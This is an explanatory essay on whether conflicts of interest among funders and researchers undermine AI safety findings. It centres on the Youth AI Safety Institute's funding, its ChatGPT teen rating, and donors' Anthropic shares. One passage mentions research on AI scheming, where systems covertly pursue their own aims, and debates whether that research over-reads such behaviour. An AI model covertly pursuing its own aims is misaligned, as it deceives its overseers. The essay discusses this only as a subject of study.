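# The "foxes guarding the henhouse" objection to AI safety research

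## The argument and what it predicts

Critics who raise the "foxes guarding the henhouse" objection argue that the public should trust the findings of AI safety research less because many of the people who fund, lead and staff that research also build AI, invest in it or expect great things of it. AI safety research is the work of finding out whether AI systems are dangerous and making them less so.

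The image came up in May 2026 over the Youth AI Safety Institute, a new body that tests the AI products children use. Common Sense Media (2026), an American nonprofit that advises parents on entertainment and technology, had just launched it. The Institute's funders include Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit behind the maker of ChatGPT. Fowler, in *What is AI doing to our kids*, announced that he was joining the Institute and told readers that the funders "get no say over what we publish". A former Washington Post columnist, he added that Jeff Bezos's ownership of the paper never affected his criticism of Amazon. The technology writer John Gruber (2026) replied on his blog, Daring Fireball. He sincerely wished Fowler luck and granted that someone has to pay the salaries, but he was sceptical about "the foxes funding the henhouse inspectors".

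In Gruber's version of the objection, companies help pay the Institute to do the checking, whereas the proverb's fox guards the henhouse itself. A company that tests its own model before release is close to the proverb. AI safety research includes both arrangements. Some researchers work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to act in accordance with human values. Others study the inner workings of models or test them for dangerous abilities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* traces modern alignment research to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute 25 years ago, and reports that most academics dismissed the subject as fringe until quite recently. AI companies and nonprofits now do a growing share of the work, while universities lag because they lack money and computing power. Many of the nonprofits depend on grants from donors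 who worry about transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. (Transformer's own main funder, Coefficient Giving, is one of those donors.) Governments are also involved, and *We Make Sure Kids’ Pajamas Are Safe. Why Not Their AI?* (Reed, 2026) counts a dozen national safety institutes.

### The premises

Spelled out, the objection runs like this:

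1. The people who oversee AI have a stake in it.
2. People with a stake in a question tend to reach conclusions that favour the stake.
3. Nothing now in place offsets that tendency.
4. So their conclusions deserve less trust than the same conclusions would from people without a stake.

The argument's conclusion is comparative, so a critic can accept that a given safety finding is true and still hold that readers had less reason to believe it than if it had come from another source.

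Premise 1 can be checked against the record, and whether it holds varies by organisation. The premise must also specify which way the stake would influence the research. Common Sense Media models its Institute on crash-test ratings for cars, and Reed cites the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety as a precedent. Car insurers fund that body, and they lose money when cars crash, so they have a reason to want strict testing. Anthropic and OpenAI are in the position of the carmakers, which makes the precedent weaker than it looks, though the companies do have some reason to want an examiner people believe. Fowler argues that without independent research many families and educators will continue to reject AI. Common Sense Media's *Leaders Gather for Inaugural Copenhagen Youth AI Summit* (2026) reports a European poll, commissioned by the organisation, in which only 8% of parents trusted AI companies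 to prioritise teenagers' safety. A good rating would do little for a company if everybody thought the company had bought it. It is harder to say how long a company would keep wanting a credible examiner once it started losing customers because of a rating.

Premise 2 describes a tendency across many people and is not an accusation of bad faith against anyone in particular, so Fowler's comparison with Bezos answers only part of it. Fowler may be as immune to his funders' influence as he says, but a stake could still affect whom an organisation hires, which products it tests first, and where it sets the threshold for passing.

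The Institute has taken some steps that address premise 3. Youth AI Safety Institute's *We're crash-testing AI* discloses that some funders make AI products that the Institute tests, and claims complete editorial independence over published results. Common Sense Media also bars current employees and affiliates of funders from the Institute's board of advisors. Disclosure lets readers discount a finding but does not reduce the pressure from funders, and the bar on advisors does not cover former employees. Neither measure stops an unhappy funder from not renewing its funding the next year. Duffy (2026), in *Child safety lab launching ‘independent crash testing’ for AI tools*, puts the Institute's annual budget at $20 million.

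The stakes discussed so far have been financial, meaning equity, a salary, a grant or a contract whose value depends on how AI, or one AI company, fares. Critics of AI safety research often also have in mind a belief stake, which is a commitment of reputation, identity or hope to some view about AI, with no money attached. Either kind of stake can create a conflict of interest, which is a second interest that could bias a professional judgement, whether or not it does.

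Financial stakes and belief stakes call for different remedies. An investor can declare shares, sell them, or step aside from a decision, but nobody can sell a conviction. It is also harder to tell which way a belief stake will bias someone. A technology booster, someone who expects great benefits from advanced AI and promotes, funds or builds it, has reason to hope that the systems are safe. A researcher who has warned of catastrophe for ten years has a reputation that depends on the danger being real. The same person can be both, and can also own shares.

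This argument risks proving too much. A professor who made a name by dismissing the dangers of AI has a belief stake, and so does a campaigner for children's safety. If belief stakes alone discredited a source, nobody who had thought about AI for long could speak about it. The charge is more serious when a whole field shares one belief, because then no colleague nearby has a motive to find the mistake. Transformer quotes a team of researchers who raise this worry about the study of "scheming", in which AI systems covertly pursue aims of their own. They compare it with research fifty years ago on whether apes could learn language, in which researchers who hoped for a positive answer read too much into what the animals did. They observe that the papers on scheming come mostly from a small, overlapping set of authors in a tight-knit community that has long argued that human-level AI may be near.

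### Leniency, exaggeration and crowding out

Critics disagree about which way a stake in the outcome would bias the findings. The disagreement matters because different versions of the objection predict different mistakes.

In the leniency version, overseers go easy on the companies. Unsafe products would pass the overseers' tests, a funder's product would score better than an equally good product from a rival, and bad news would come out late, softened or not at all. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that claims about how good AI will be face "a much, much lower bar" inside the company than claims about its downsides.

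In the exaggeration version of the objection, researchers overstate how dangerous AI is, and therefore how powerful it is. Alarm can keep donations coming, and some critics regard it as marketing, because a product that could cause a catastrophe must be impressive. If they are right, frightening results should be weaker when outsiders repeat the experiments. The researchers who drew the comparison with apes fear a milder form of exaggeration, in which people who sincerely worry about AI may be "naturally prone to over-interpret" what they see as rogue behaviour. AI companies are sensitive to the charge. Kahn (2026) reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used X in August 2026 to defend the way his company talks about AI risks.

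The objection can also be about crowding out, where speculative risks such as human extinction take up money and staff, leaving only the remainder for harms that people suffer now. This could be true even if every published study were sound, so the evidence would have to come from budgets and research agendas rather than error rates. Duffy writes that existing outside safety organisations largely concentrate on society-wide and existential risks, from job losses to extinction. In an interview for *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* (Hendrix, 2026), Bruce Reed, the head of AI at Common Sense Media, said of the national institutes that "none of them focus on the immediate harms to kids". Reed was launching an institute to fill that gap, so he had an interest in saying it existed.

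Evidence for one of these versions can be evidence against another. A report that a model is dangerous tends to count against the leniency version and support the suspicion of exaggeration, while a report that it is safe does the reverse. A critic who cites both reports as proof of the same corruption has a theory that no result could count against. A critic can, however, combine the two versions coherently. A company might play down the harms for which a court could hold it liable today and play up the power of its future systems. Transformer describes something similar under the name "safety-washing", in which executives warn of catastrophe, then present themselves as the responsible people who must build the technology before others do. But this combined version predicts reassuring findings about present products and alarming ones about future systems, and a critic has to commit to that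 prediction before looking at the results.

The Institute has already supplied a small test. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published on 7 October 2026, rates OpenAI's new mode for users under 18 an "Unacceptable Risk" and calls on the company to keep teenagers off ChatGPT for now. The testers ran a set of prompts in July and early August, before OpenAI launched the mode, and repeated them after the launch on the same kinds of accounts, for a total of more than 4,000 prompts. On more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, they explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, and the parent received no alert. ChatGPT also failed to refer the user to outside help in more than one in four of the cases where the testers judged that it should have.

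This result counts against the leniency version. The OpenAI Foundation partly funds the Institute, but the Institute gave OpenAI's product the same kind of rating it had given to products from companies that do not fund it. The Institute says in the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026) that OpenAI saw a draft to check its factual accuracy but had no say over the findings.

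A critic could point to Anthropic instead. The Youth AI Safety Institute's list of recent product reviews rates Claude "moderate", but rates Google Search's AI features and xAI's chatbot Grok "unacceptable", and neither Google nor xAI is among the funders the Institute names. Yet Axios' *Chatbots pose unique risks to teens* (2024) reports that Common Sense Media called Claude a "minimal risk" in August 2024, so its judgement has grown harsher. The moderate rating also dates from March 2026, about six weeks before the Institute's launch. Claude may simply be the safer product, and a handful of ratings of quite different products isn't enough to tell whether its better rating reflects favour or quality.

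*Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that much of the testing of parental alerts took place before the parents' and teenagers' accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. OpenAI also says that its own larger-scale data show ChatGPT displaying hotline information to under-18s more often during the period. If OpenAI is right about the timing, the Institute overstated its most alarming finding. The Institute instead infers that the system responds more to accumulated history than to the severity of what a teenager writes, because its testers did receive alerts on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations.

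There are other interests besides money from the OpenAI Foundation. Common Sense Media sponsored Adam's Law, a California statute on chatbots and children that takes effect in July 2027. The assessment found that ChatGPT failed tests tied to three of the law's requirements, and an organisation promoting the law can use that finding. But OpenAI endorsed the same law, and it has the most direct interest in disputing the tests. The Institute also credited the protections that worked, including ChatGPT's refusal of explicit sexual role play. It might have left these out if it were set on raising alarm.

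The Institute is a modest counterexample to the claim about crowding out, since AI companies are helping to pay for research on present harms to children. It does not show how the rest of the field divides its money.

### What a source's interest does to its word

Safety researchers can reply that the objection commits the genetic fallacy, which is rejecting a claim because of its source without examining the claim itself. Whether the alerts reached the parents doesn't depend on who paid the testers. The reply is sound but limited. A researcher's funding or shareholding doesn't change whether an experiment is flawed or a proof is valid.

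Readers can disregard an evaluator's motives only when they can check the work themselves. Samuel Johnson compared testimony to an arrow from a longbow, whose force depends on the archer's strength, and argument to an arrow from a crossbow, which has the same force even when a child shoots it. When an evaluator publishes the prompts, the model's answers and the scoring rules, readers can repeat the work, which makes the evaluation close to an argument. If the evaluator publishes only a verdict, readers are relying on testimony and have to ask how often the evaluator calls unsafe models safe. The evaluator's interest in the answer is directly relevant to that question.

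Most safety findings combine a fact that outsiders can check with a judgment about what it means. Anyone with a test account can check whether teenagers can leave ChatGPT's Study Hours, a setting meant to steer homework chats towards tutoring, and OpenAI agrees that they can. Common Sense Media counts this as a failed control, while OpenAI told Fried that it had designed the setting to be flexible. The Institute also made a judgment when it chose to treat a score below 95% on certain severe harms as crossing a red line. Readers who cannot assess such judgments themselves have to rely on the people who made them.

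A made-up example shows how much an evaluator's conflict of interest can matter. Suppose that 100 of 200 AI models are safe and the other 100 are unsafe. An independent evaluator rates 90% of the safe models and 20% of the unsafe ones as safe, while a conflicted evaluator, who leans towards approval, rates 98% of the safe models and 60% of the unsafe ones as safe.

The independent evaluator approves 110 models, of which 90 are safe, so its "safe" verdict raises confidence in safety from 50% to 82%. The conflicted evaluator approves 158, of which 98 are safe, so its "safe" verdict raises confidence only to 62%. But a finding against the evaluator's interest is stronger evidence than the same finding from a neutral party, because a reluctant critic complains only about very bad models. The independent evaluator calls 90 models unsafe and is right about 80, so its verdict raises confidence that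 a model is unsafe to 89%. The conflicted evaluator calls only 42 unsafe and is right about 40, which raises that confidence to 95%.

The table adds an evaluator who leans the other way, towards alarm, with the conflicted evaluator's error rates in mirror image.

| Evaluator | Safe models called "safe" | Unsafe models called "safe" | Confidence in safety after "safe" | Confidence in danger after "unsafe" |
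|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 90% | 20% | 82% | 89% |
| Leans towards approval | 98% | 60% | 62% | 95% |
| Leans towards alarm | 40% | 2% | 95% | 62% |

An evaluator who leans towards approval is more credible when criticizing a model, but catches only 40 of the 100 unsafe models, where the independent one catches 80. Disclosure also helps readers judge how far to trust a "safe" verdict. A reader who can't tell whether the evaluator is independent or leans towards approval, and thinks the two equally likely, should have about 70% confidence in that verdict. That figure rises to 82% if the reader learns that the evaluator is independent and falls to 62% if the evaluator leans towards approval.

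The example leaves out strategy. An evaluator who knows that readers give extra credit to findings that go against the evaluator's interest could publish a few minor ones to make the rest more believable. The example also leaves out the crowding-out version of the objection, which concerns faults that nobody looks for, because every evaluator in the example examines the same models for the same faults.

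The bottom two rows bear on the ChatGPT rating. A reader who thinks of the Institute mainly as a recipient of OpenAI Foundation money should give "Unacceptable Risk" extra weight, as a finding against the Institute's own interest, while a reader who thinks of it mainly as a campaigning organisation with a law to promote should give the rating less weight. Both would be applying the objection correctly, so they would need to settle which interest is stronger before they could use the objection to decide how far to believe the rating.

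## Who funds and leads AI safety organisations

The first premise of the objection, that the people who oversee AI have a stake in it, has been partly true of AI safety research from the beginning. The field's oldest organisation, Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), started as an attempt to build AI sooner. He founded it in 2000 with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins, and until 2013 it was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. He then came to worry that machines smarter than people would be dangerous, and from 2005 the Institute, based in Silicon Valley, worked on those risks. The investor Peter Thiel helped pay for its conference, the Singularity Summit.

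### How safety donors became shareholders

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, began giving to the Institute after reading Yudkowsky. He and Thiel were also early investors in DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014. Elon Musk gave $10 million for research grants to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tallinn had helped to found, after attending its AI conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015. By the end of that year he had co-founded OpenAI, and he later started xAI.

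In 2017, Open Philanthropy, the largest AI safety donor, promised OpenAI $30 million over three years and received a board seat in return. The seat went to Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy. OpenAI was still purely a nonprofit, so the grant came with no shares. Open Philanthropy's write-up of the grant disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei, whose brother Dario was then a researcher at OpenAI. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. It gets most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

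People in the movement still argue about the $30 million grant to OpenAI. Karnofsky later said in an interview that part of its purpose was to help with OpenAI's governance at an early and important time. He accepted that faster AI progress is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare, but he thought OpenAI had also set some good precedents. Defenders add that the grant was trivial next to the sums OpenAI later raised, so it can hardly have sped the company up. Critics think the money mattered less than the endorsement, which encouraged talented people from effective altruism to work there, and they suspect that those people's work brought powerful AI closer. Nobody can test what would have happened without the grant, but the field's main donor did choose to help govern a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models) because it hoped to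 do more good from inside.

Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was the next large donor, and he combined funding AI safety with investing in AI more directly. *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*, a Swedish news article in Dagens PS, describes him as an early investor in Anthropic through FTX and its sister firm, Alameda Research. The newsletter Augment Pulse puts the holding at roughly 8% of the company. For part of 2022, his businesses therefore owned a substantial share of a frontier developer while his charitable fund paid for research into the dangers of AI. FTX collapsed that November, and a court later sentenced him to 25 years in prison. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* (2026), an article in the newsletter Inside the Black Box, estimates that AI safety lost about $32 million a year in grants. FTX's bankruptcy estate sold Anthropic shares in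 2024 for a reported $884 million, though these may not have been the whole stake.

In most of these cases the donor worried about AI before acquiring the stake, sometimes in the hope of influencing the company. These donors are therefore unlikely to have taken up AI safety to protect an investment, but the investment may still have affected their judgement.

Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI don't show whether an Anthropic shareholder would fund a campaign to stop Anthropic. Open Philanthropy recommended grants of about $2.1 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020, before Anthropic existed. MIRI now campaigns for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI that is smarter than people, which would be ruinous for AI companies, but it announced its turn to campaigning only in January 2024.

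### How large each funder's share is

Coefficient Giving is widely said to have put about $336 million into AI safety, or 30–40% of all the money the field has received, but neither figure is confirmed. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* repeats both without showing a calculation, and describes the $336 million first as spending on AI safety since 2017, then as spending on all causes since 2011. The second description must be wrong, because KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* puts Coefficient Giving's total since 2014 at more than $8 billion.

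The website EA Crux Project also gives the $336 million figure, but describes it as 12% of the more than $4 billion that Moskovitz and Tuna have given since 2011. It is about 8% of $4 billion. It would be 12% of $2.8 billion, so the 12% figure may well date from when the couple had given about that much. If AI safety still received 12% of the money, Coefficient Giving's total for the field would now be more than $480 million.

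Coefficient Giving's share is harder to check, since it depends on what counts as the field. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* lists three other large sources: the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn backs, with $150 million since 2019; Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors and directs their money, with $198 million; and a $10.9 million programme at America's National Science Foundation. Together with Coefficient Giving's $336 million and one year of FTX grants, these total about $727 million, of which Coefficient Giving accounts for 46%. In 2023 the British government set aside £100 million (about $125 million at the time) for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. Including that sum lowers Coefficient Giving's share to 39%.

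This estimate is rough. The amounts cover different years, and some of the money may be counted twice because the National Science Foundation ran its programme jointly with Open Philanthropy. The total also leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, so 30–40% is a reasonable guess for research outside the companies but could be far too high for the whole field.

| Funder | Best available figure | Tie to an AI company |
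|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $336 million for AI safety, unconfirmed and probably out of date | Moskovitz and Tuna invested early in Anthropic |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $150 million since 2019, not all of it necessarily for AI | Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round |
| Longview Philanthropy | $198 million for reducing AI risk | Depends on the donors it advises |
| FTX | About $32 million a year, ended in November 2022 | Roughly 8% of Anthropic |
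| US National Science Foundation | $10.9 million | No shares, but Open Philanthropy was a partner |
| British government | £100 million set aside in 2023 | No shares, but it wants a domestic AI industry |

An organisation can depend on one donor even if that donor supplies a minority of the field's money. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Open Philanthropy provided nearly half the operating revenue between 2022 and 2023 of the Center for AI Safety, which organised a well-known public statement on the risk of extinction. It also cites the tax filings of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that tests methods for keeping AI systems under control, which had revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. Open Philanthropy's grants database lists about $25 million to Redwood over the years.

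The filing doesn't list the donors behind the drop, and the drop may look worse than it was. American nonprofits often record a multi-year grant as income in the year the donor promises it, so steady support can appear as one year of very high income followed by one of very low income. Still, an organisation with accounts like these has to care a great deal about what a few people think of its work.

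### Moskovitz, Tallinn and Karnofsky

Critics pay most attention to the Anthropic shares that Moskovitz and Tuna acquired as early investors but no longer own personally. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* cites Forbes' reporting that the couple moved a stake into an unnamed nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. Forbes valued the stake at $500 million by that November and later estimated that it could be as much as 0.8% of the company. A 0.8% stake would have been worth more than $7 billion in May 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, and $12 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation of its stock-market debut that November. The actual stake may be smaller, because 0.8% is the top of Forbes' range and any new shares issued since the estimate would have diluted it.

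Moskovitz has answered that the shares are "entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit". A spokesperson told the New York Times that the couple had transferred the stake to avoid profiting from it. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, has written that the shares did not go to his organisation. Outsiders can't confirm where they went. Good Ventures Foundation's latest available tax filing reports $10.1 billion in assets and lists hundreds of public stocks by name, but it groups private holdings under general headings, and Anthropic was still private.

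If the account is right, the transfer answers the charge that Moskovitz funds AI safety to enrich himself. A smaller conflict remains, because a charity that owns Anthropic shares can give away more when the price rises, and its staff may care about that at least as much as an investor cares about a dividend. A defender could reply that people who think AI might kill everyone have a much stronger interest in knowing the truth about it than in a larger grants budget. That is a good reply as long as the staff still think AI might kill everyone. Selling the shares would remove the conflict without requiring anyone to judge their sincerity.

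In September 2026 the writer Kevin Bass alleged in a viral post that Moskovitz's Anthropic equity helps to fund METR, which evaluates Anthropic's models, and called for a Congressional investigation. Protos reported the allegation but did not check whether it was true. METR says it accepts no money from AI companies, and the public documents do not link any Anthropic shares to it.

Tallinn's tie to Anthropic is easier to document. He led the company's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021, and EA Crux Project puts its value before that investment at $550 million. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that he has an observer's seat on Anthropic's board and is the main funder of SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on how they manage risk. An Anthropic researcher is on SaferAI's advisory board and gives input on how the ratings work, and Anthropic regularly ranks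 first in them.

Anthropic may deserve its first place in SaferAI's ranking, and SaferAI has lowered its score twice, from 2.2 to 1.9 and then to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. Tallinn also signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which asked every laboratory to stop training its most powerful systems for six months. He had owned Anthropic shares for nearly two years by then, so his signature is evidence against the view that his investments determine what he says about AI. But SaferAI publishes no policy on disclosing conflicts of interest, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, so a reader who sees only the ranking cannot easily learn about the connection.

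The closest personal tie is Karnofsky's marriage to Daniela Amodei. He co-founded Open Philanthropy and led it as chief executive, and later as co-chief executive. She left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic and is now its president. *Holden Karnofsky*, the Carnegie Endowment's profile of him from his time as a visiting scholar there, discloses the marriage and his financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife. He joined Anthropic himself in January 2025. Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported in Fortune that the company had hired him, without announcing it, to help with its safety strategy.

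Anthropic submitted its share-sale filing to the American securities regulator on 26 October 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Mint's *IPO* reports from the filing that Daniela Amodei holds about 241.4 million shares. At the offer price of $83, they were worth about $20 billion, roughly twice the assets in the Good Ventures filing.

Karnofsky no longer decides Coefficient Giving's grants. His marriage mattered more for grantmaking between Anthropic's founding in 2021 and his departure from Open Philanthropy, when he helped to run the largest safety funder and his wife was president of a company that its grantees studied. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that his job at Anthropic has influenced Coefficient Giving's decisions. It also claims that no mechanism exists to prevent such influence, but offers no documents to support this claim about another organisation's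 internal rules. There is a public record of the marriage, the move and the shares, but not of any effect on a particular grant.

### Grants from Anthropic's founders and staff

For most of the field's history, the only AI safety donors who held shares in AI companies were a handful of investors. Anthropic's stock-market listing on 19 November 2026 may add thousands of its employees to that group. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, which KSL values at $112 billion at the offer price of $83 a share. That figure matches the filing if the seventh founder holds about as many shares as the other six, who have between 240 and 244 million each. Each founder would keep about $4 billion. They have named no recipients, and Dagens PS notes that the pledges are voluntary and that the founders can withdraw them.

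Staff giving is further along. Employees can pledge shares to charities of their choice, and Anthropic matches them three to one for longer-serving staff and one to one for newer staff, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which summarises a TechCrunch analysis. About half the employees take part, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). In the filing, Anthropic says it has reserved more than 550 million shares to meet its obligations under pledges made before 30 September. TechCrunch estimates that employees have pledged about $23 billion and that the company's contribution could be about $53 billion.

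Anthropic has also put 5% of its shares, worth around $80 billion at the price TechCrunch used, into a new Public Benefit Fund. The fund, the staff pledges and the company's match add up to the $156 billion in the headline, so most or all of the founders' $112 billion would be in addition to that total.

Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety. TechCrunch's interviews with employees and institutions suggest that organisations linked to effective altruism and AI safety research are likely recipients. The fund's first commitment, $200 million, is for studying AI's effects on workers. The founders' history suggests sympathy with effective altruism. CNN's *Why Anthropic is obsessed with existential risk* (2026) reports that in 2010 Dario Amodei was one of the first people to sign the Giving What We Can pledge to donate at least 10% of one's income. He told the New York Times in 2023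 that he was sympathetic to the movement's ideas but disliked dividing people into tribes, and his sister says she does not identify as an effective altruist.

The staff as a whole may be less committed. Dagens PS cites a Financial Times count of more than 60 current and former Anthropic employees who have taken the Giving What We Can pledge. Anthropic now has about 5,300 employees, so if all 60 still worked there, they would make up just over 1% of the company. Their share of the money could easily be much larger, since early employees tend to hold the most stock and were more likely to be effective altruists, but nobody has published figures on that.

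If one per cent of the staff pledges and the company's match went to AI safety, it would come to about $760 million, more than twice the $336 million that people quote for Coefficient Giving's total AI safety funding to date. Berger said in July 2026 that Coefficient Giving might grow a lot but that he did not expect it to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role". If he is right, safety organisations will have more potential donors and will be able to replace a funder who objects to a finding more easily. But many of those donors will have the same employer, and their gifts will depend on its share price.

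A charity could come to share employees' financial interest in the company. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until the spring of 2027, so a research group that expects a gift will spend months hoping the price holds up. The shares fell below the offer price within days of the listing. If the group publishes a damaging study of Claude during those months, it could reduce the value of its own grant, though probably by very little, since one study seldom moves the share price of a trillion-dollar company. A more realistic worry is that the study would annoy the donor. The incentive disappears once the charity receives and sells the shares, which is a reason to sell quickly.

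Employees who give shares away keep some influence over Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) describes the share structure. The founders together control a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, and the Public Benefit Fund's shares have no vote. Employees receive another class of share, which carries votes on certain special matters but no claim on profits. They get these shares almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. As a result, the staff who give the most to outside organisations, possibly including some that scrutinise Anthropic, will also have the most say among employees in those special votes.

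### Money with no such tie

Governments are the largest group of funders that hold no shares in AI companies for profit and have no family connection to them. Britain's £100 million, for instance, came from taxpayers. But ministers also want AI companies to invest in their countries, and they might review the budget of an institute that scared those companies away.

Older American foundations, including Hewlett, MacArthur, Sloan and Templeton, have also started to fund work on AI safety and governance. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* lists the Pew Charitable Trusts among METR's donors. These foundations made their money long before modern AI and support many other causes, so their programmes do not depend on AI turning out to be either wonderful or catastrophic. They are also newer to the subject, and some may have to rely on advisers from the community whose influence critics want to balance.

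The biggest single exception to the pattern came from cryptocurrency. Vitalik Buterin, who co-created Ethereum, gave MIRI several million dollars' worth of it in 2021. That year he also gave the Future of Life Institute a different cryptocurrency, valued in the institute's accounts at about $665 million. That is nearly twice the figure quoted for Coefficient Giving's whole AI safety programme, although the institute did not receive it all in usable cash and has not spent it all on research. The institute later published the letter asking for a six-month pause. Its largest donor's fortune did not come from AI, but it still has a financial tie to the industry through Tallinn, one of its founders, who is an Anthropic investor.

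A test of independence that ruled out any financial stake in AI would exclude almost every funder with an endowment. Large foundations usually own a broad range of public stocks, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet, and those with index funds will probably own some Anthropic stock before long. If a safety finding halved an AI company's share price, a foundation with 1% of its assets in that company would lose 0.5% of its assets, while a donor whose whole gift consisted of the company's stock would lose half the gift's value.

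## Belief in transformative AI as a stake, and the charge that warnings are marketing

A funder who owns no AI shares can still have a stake in the belief that AI will transform the world, and critics say that most of the people who built the field of AI safety have the same stake. They held this belief before they began to warn about AI, and they still share it with the technology's boosters. Other critics doubt that the heads of AI companies believe their own warnings, and think the warnings are meant to sell products or shape the law. Both charges are hard to bring against the same person, because a true believer isn't pretending, but the field is large enough to include both kinds of people.

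### The transhumanist roots of AI safety

Transhumanists hold that people should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, disease and modest intelligence. The movement took its modern form in the 1980s among the Extropians, a libertarian circle in California. Several founders of AI safety came from the Extropians' email list, including Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2005 and whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced many readers to the dangers of AI. In 2001 Yudkowsky started his own list, whose stated topics included "strategies to accelerate the Singularity", the moment when an AI starts to redesign itself and surpasses human intelligence. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, wrote for that list, according to *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*, a Salon article by the philosopher Émile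 Torres.

In *Effective Altruism*, a University of Antwerp working paper, Gleiberman (2023) interprets this history as a strategy and calls effective altruism a "Trojan horse for transhumanism". In 2002 James Hughes told fellow transhumanists that they would win more support by promising to make new technologies safe and share them fairly. That same year MIRI still told donors that their money would do the most good if spent on bringing about the Singularity. A few years later it asked for money to keep AI from destroying humanity. Gleiberman describes the change as inoculation, in which promoters admit a project's flaws early so that later criticism does less damage. On her reading, the talk of safety helped put advanced AI on research agendas, while the aim of building it stayed the same.

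Much of her case rests on Bostrom's 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste". Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian, who wants as much total wellbeing as possible, should care far more about preventing extinction than about advancing technology quickly, even though he estimated that settling the nearby galaxies one second sooner would let more than 10²⁹ additional people live. Suppose that the settled future would last a billion years. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would then gain 1% of that future, or 10 million years' worth of lives, which is a million times what would be lost by spending ten extra years on making AI safe.

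The argument could justify a very long pause, so it would be odd propaganda for a company that wants to move quickly. But Gleiberman has a point about what the argument protects. The future in question needs advanced technology, and Bostrom counts a permanent failure to develop that technology as an existential catastrophe, as he does extinction. People who accept his reasoning can easily support delaying superintelligent AI, but they will find it hard to support never building it.

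In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru argue that the push for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks, grew out of the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. The acronym covers seven related movements, including transhumanism, Extropianism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that protecting the far future should be a leading moral priority. They say that the eugenicists' prejudices persist among those building AGI, and that these people use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to escape accountability.

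They recommend that researchers build systems for defined tasks. An engineer can draw up a safety test for a program that reads X-rays, because everyone knows roughly what it should do and how it might fail, but nobody can do the same for a machine that is supposed to do everything. This recommendation doesn't depend on their history of eugenics, and many people who reject that history could still accept the recommendation.

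Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative. It covers both Yudkowsky, who wants governments to shut down the largest computer clusters, and enthusiasts who regard any delay as a form of killing, so it can't predict what the people it describes will say about a particular risk. It may still identify an assumption they share, that AGI is possible and will matter more than almost anything else. If everyone in a field makes that assumption, the field will be slow to notice evidence against it.

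Torres argues more concretely in Salon that the people who warn about AGI did more than anyone to start the race to build it. Legg and Demis Hassabis both spoke at the Singularity Summit in 2010. Hassabis then approached Thiel, who invested $1.85 million in the new DeepMind. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly teasing him, but Torres thinks Altman was right. Torres compares the people giving the warnings to someone who drills a hole in a boat and then asks to be captain, and concludes that governments should stop listening to them.

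The history is a good reason to distrust the warners' judgement about what to do next, but it doesn't justify ignoring the warning, because people who helped create a danger may well be right that it exists.

### Whether they ask if AGI is possible, or wanted

In the talk *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, Crary (2026), a philosopher at the New School in New York, disputes the shared assumption itself. She argues that longtermism lets AI leaders present their companies as a form of charity, and she quotes Musk's description of his businesses as philanthropy. If AGI leads to a future of countless happy lives, the damage AI does today seems small by comparison. She says people who speak of "AI safety" mean only the danger from a theoretical rogue machine and leave out "AI ethics", which deals with harms such as biased algorithms, lost privacy, exploited workers and heavy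 energy use.

Crary also doubts that language models will lead to AGI. She says that models would need agency to improve themselves without human direction, and that agency requires the ability to step back from an impulse and ask whether one should act on it. She sees no clear reason to expect this from language models, and regards the hope that agency will simply emerge as more religious than scientific.

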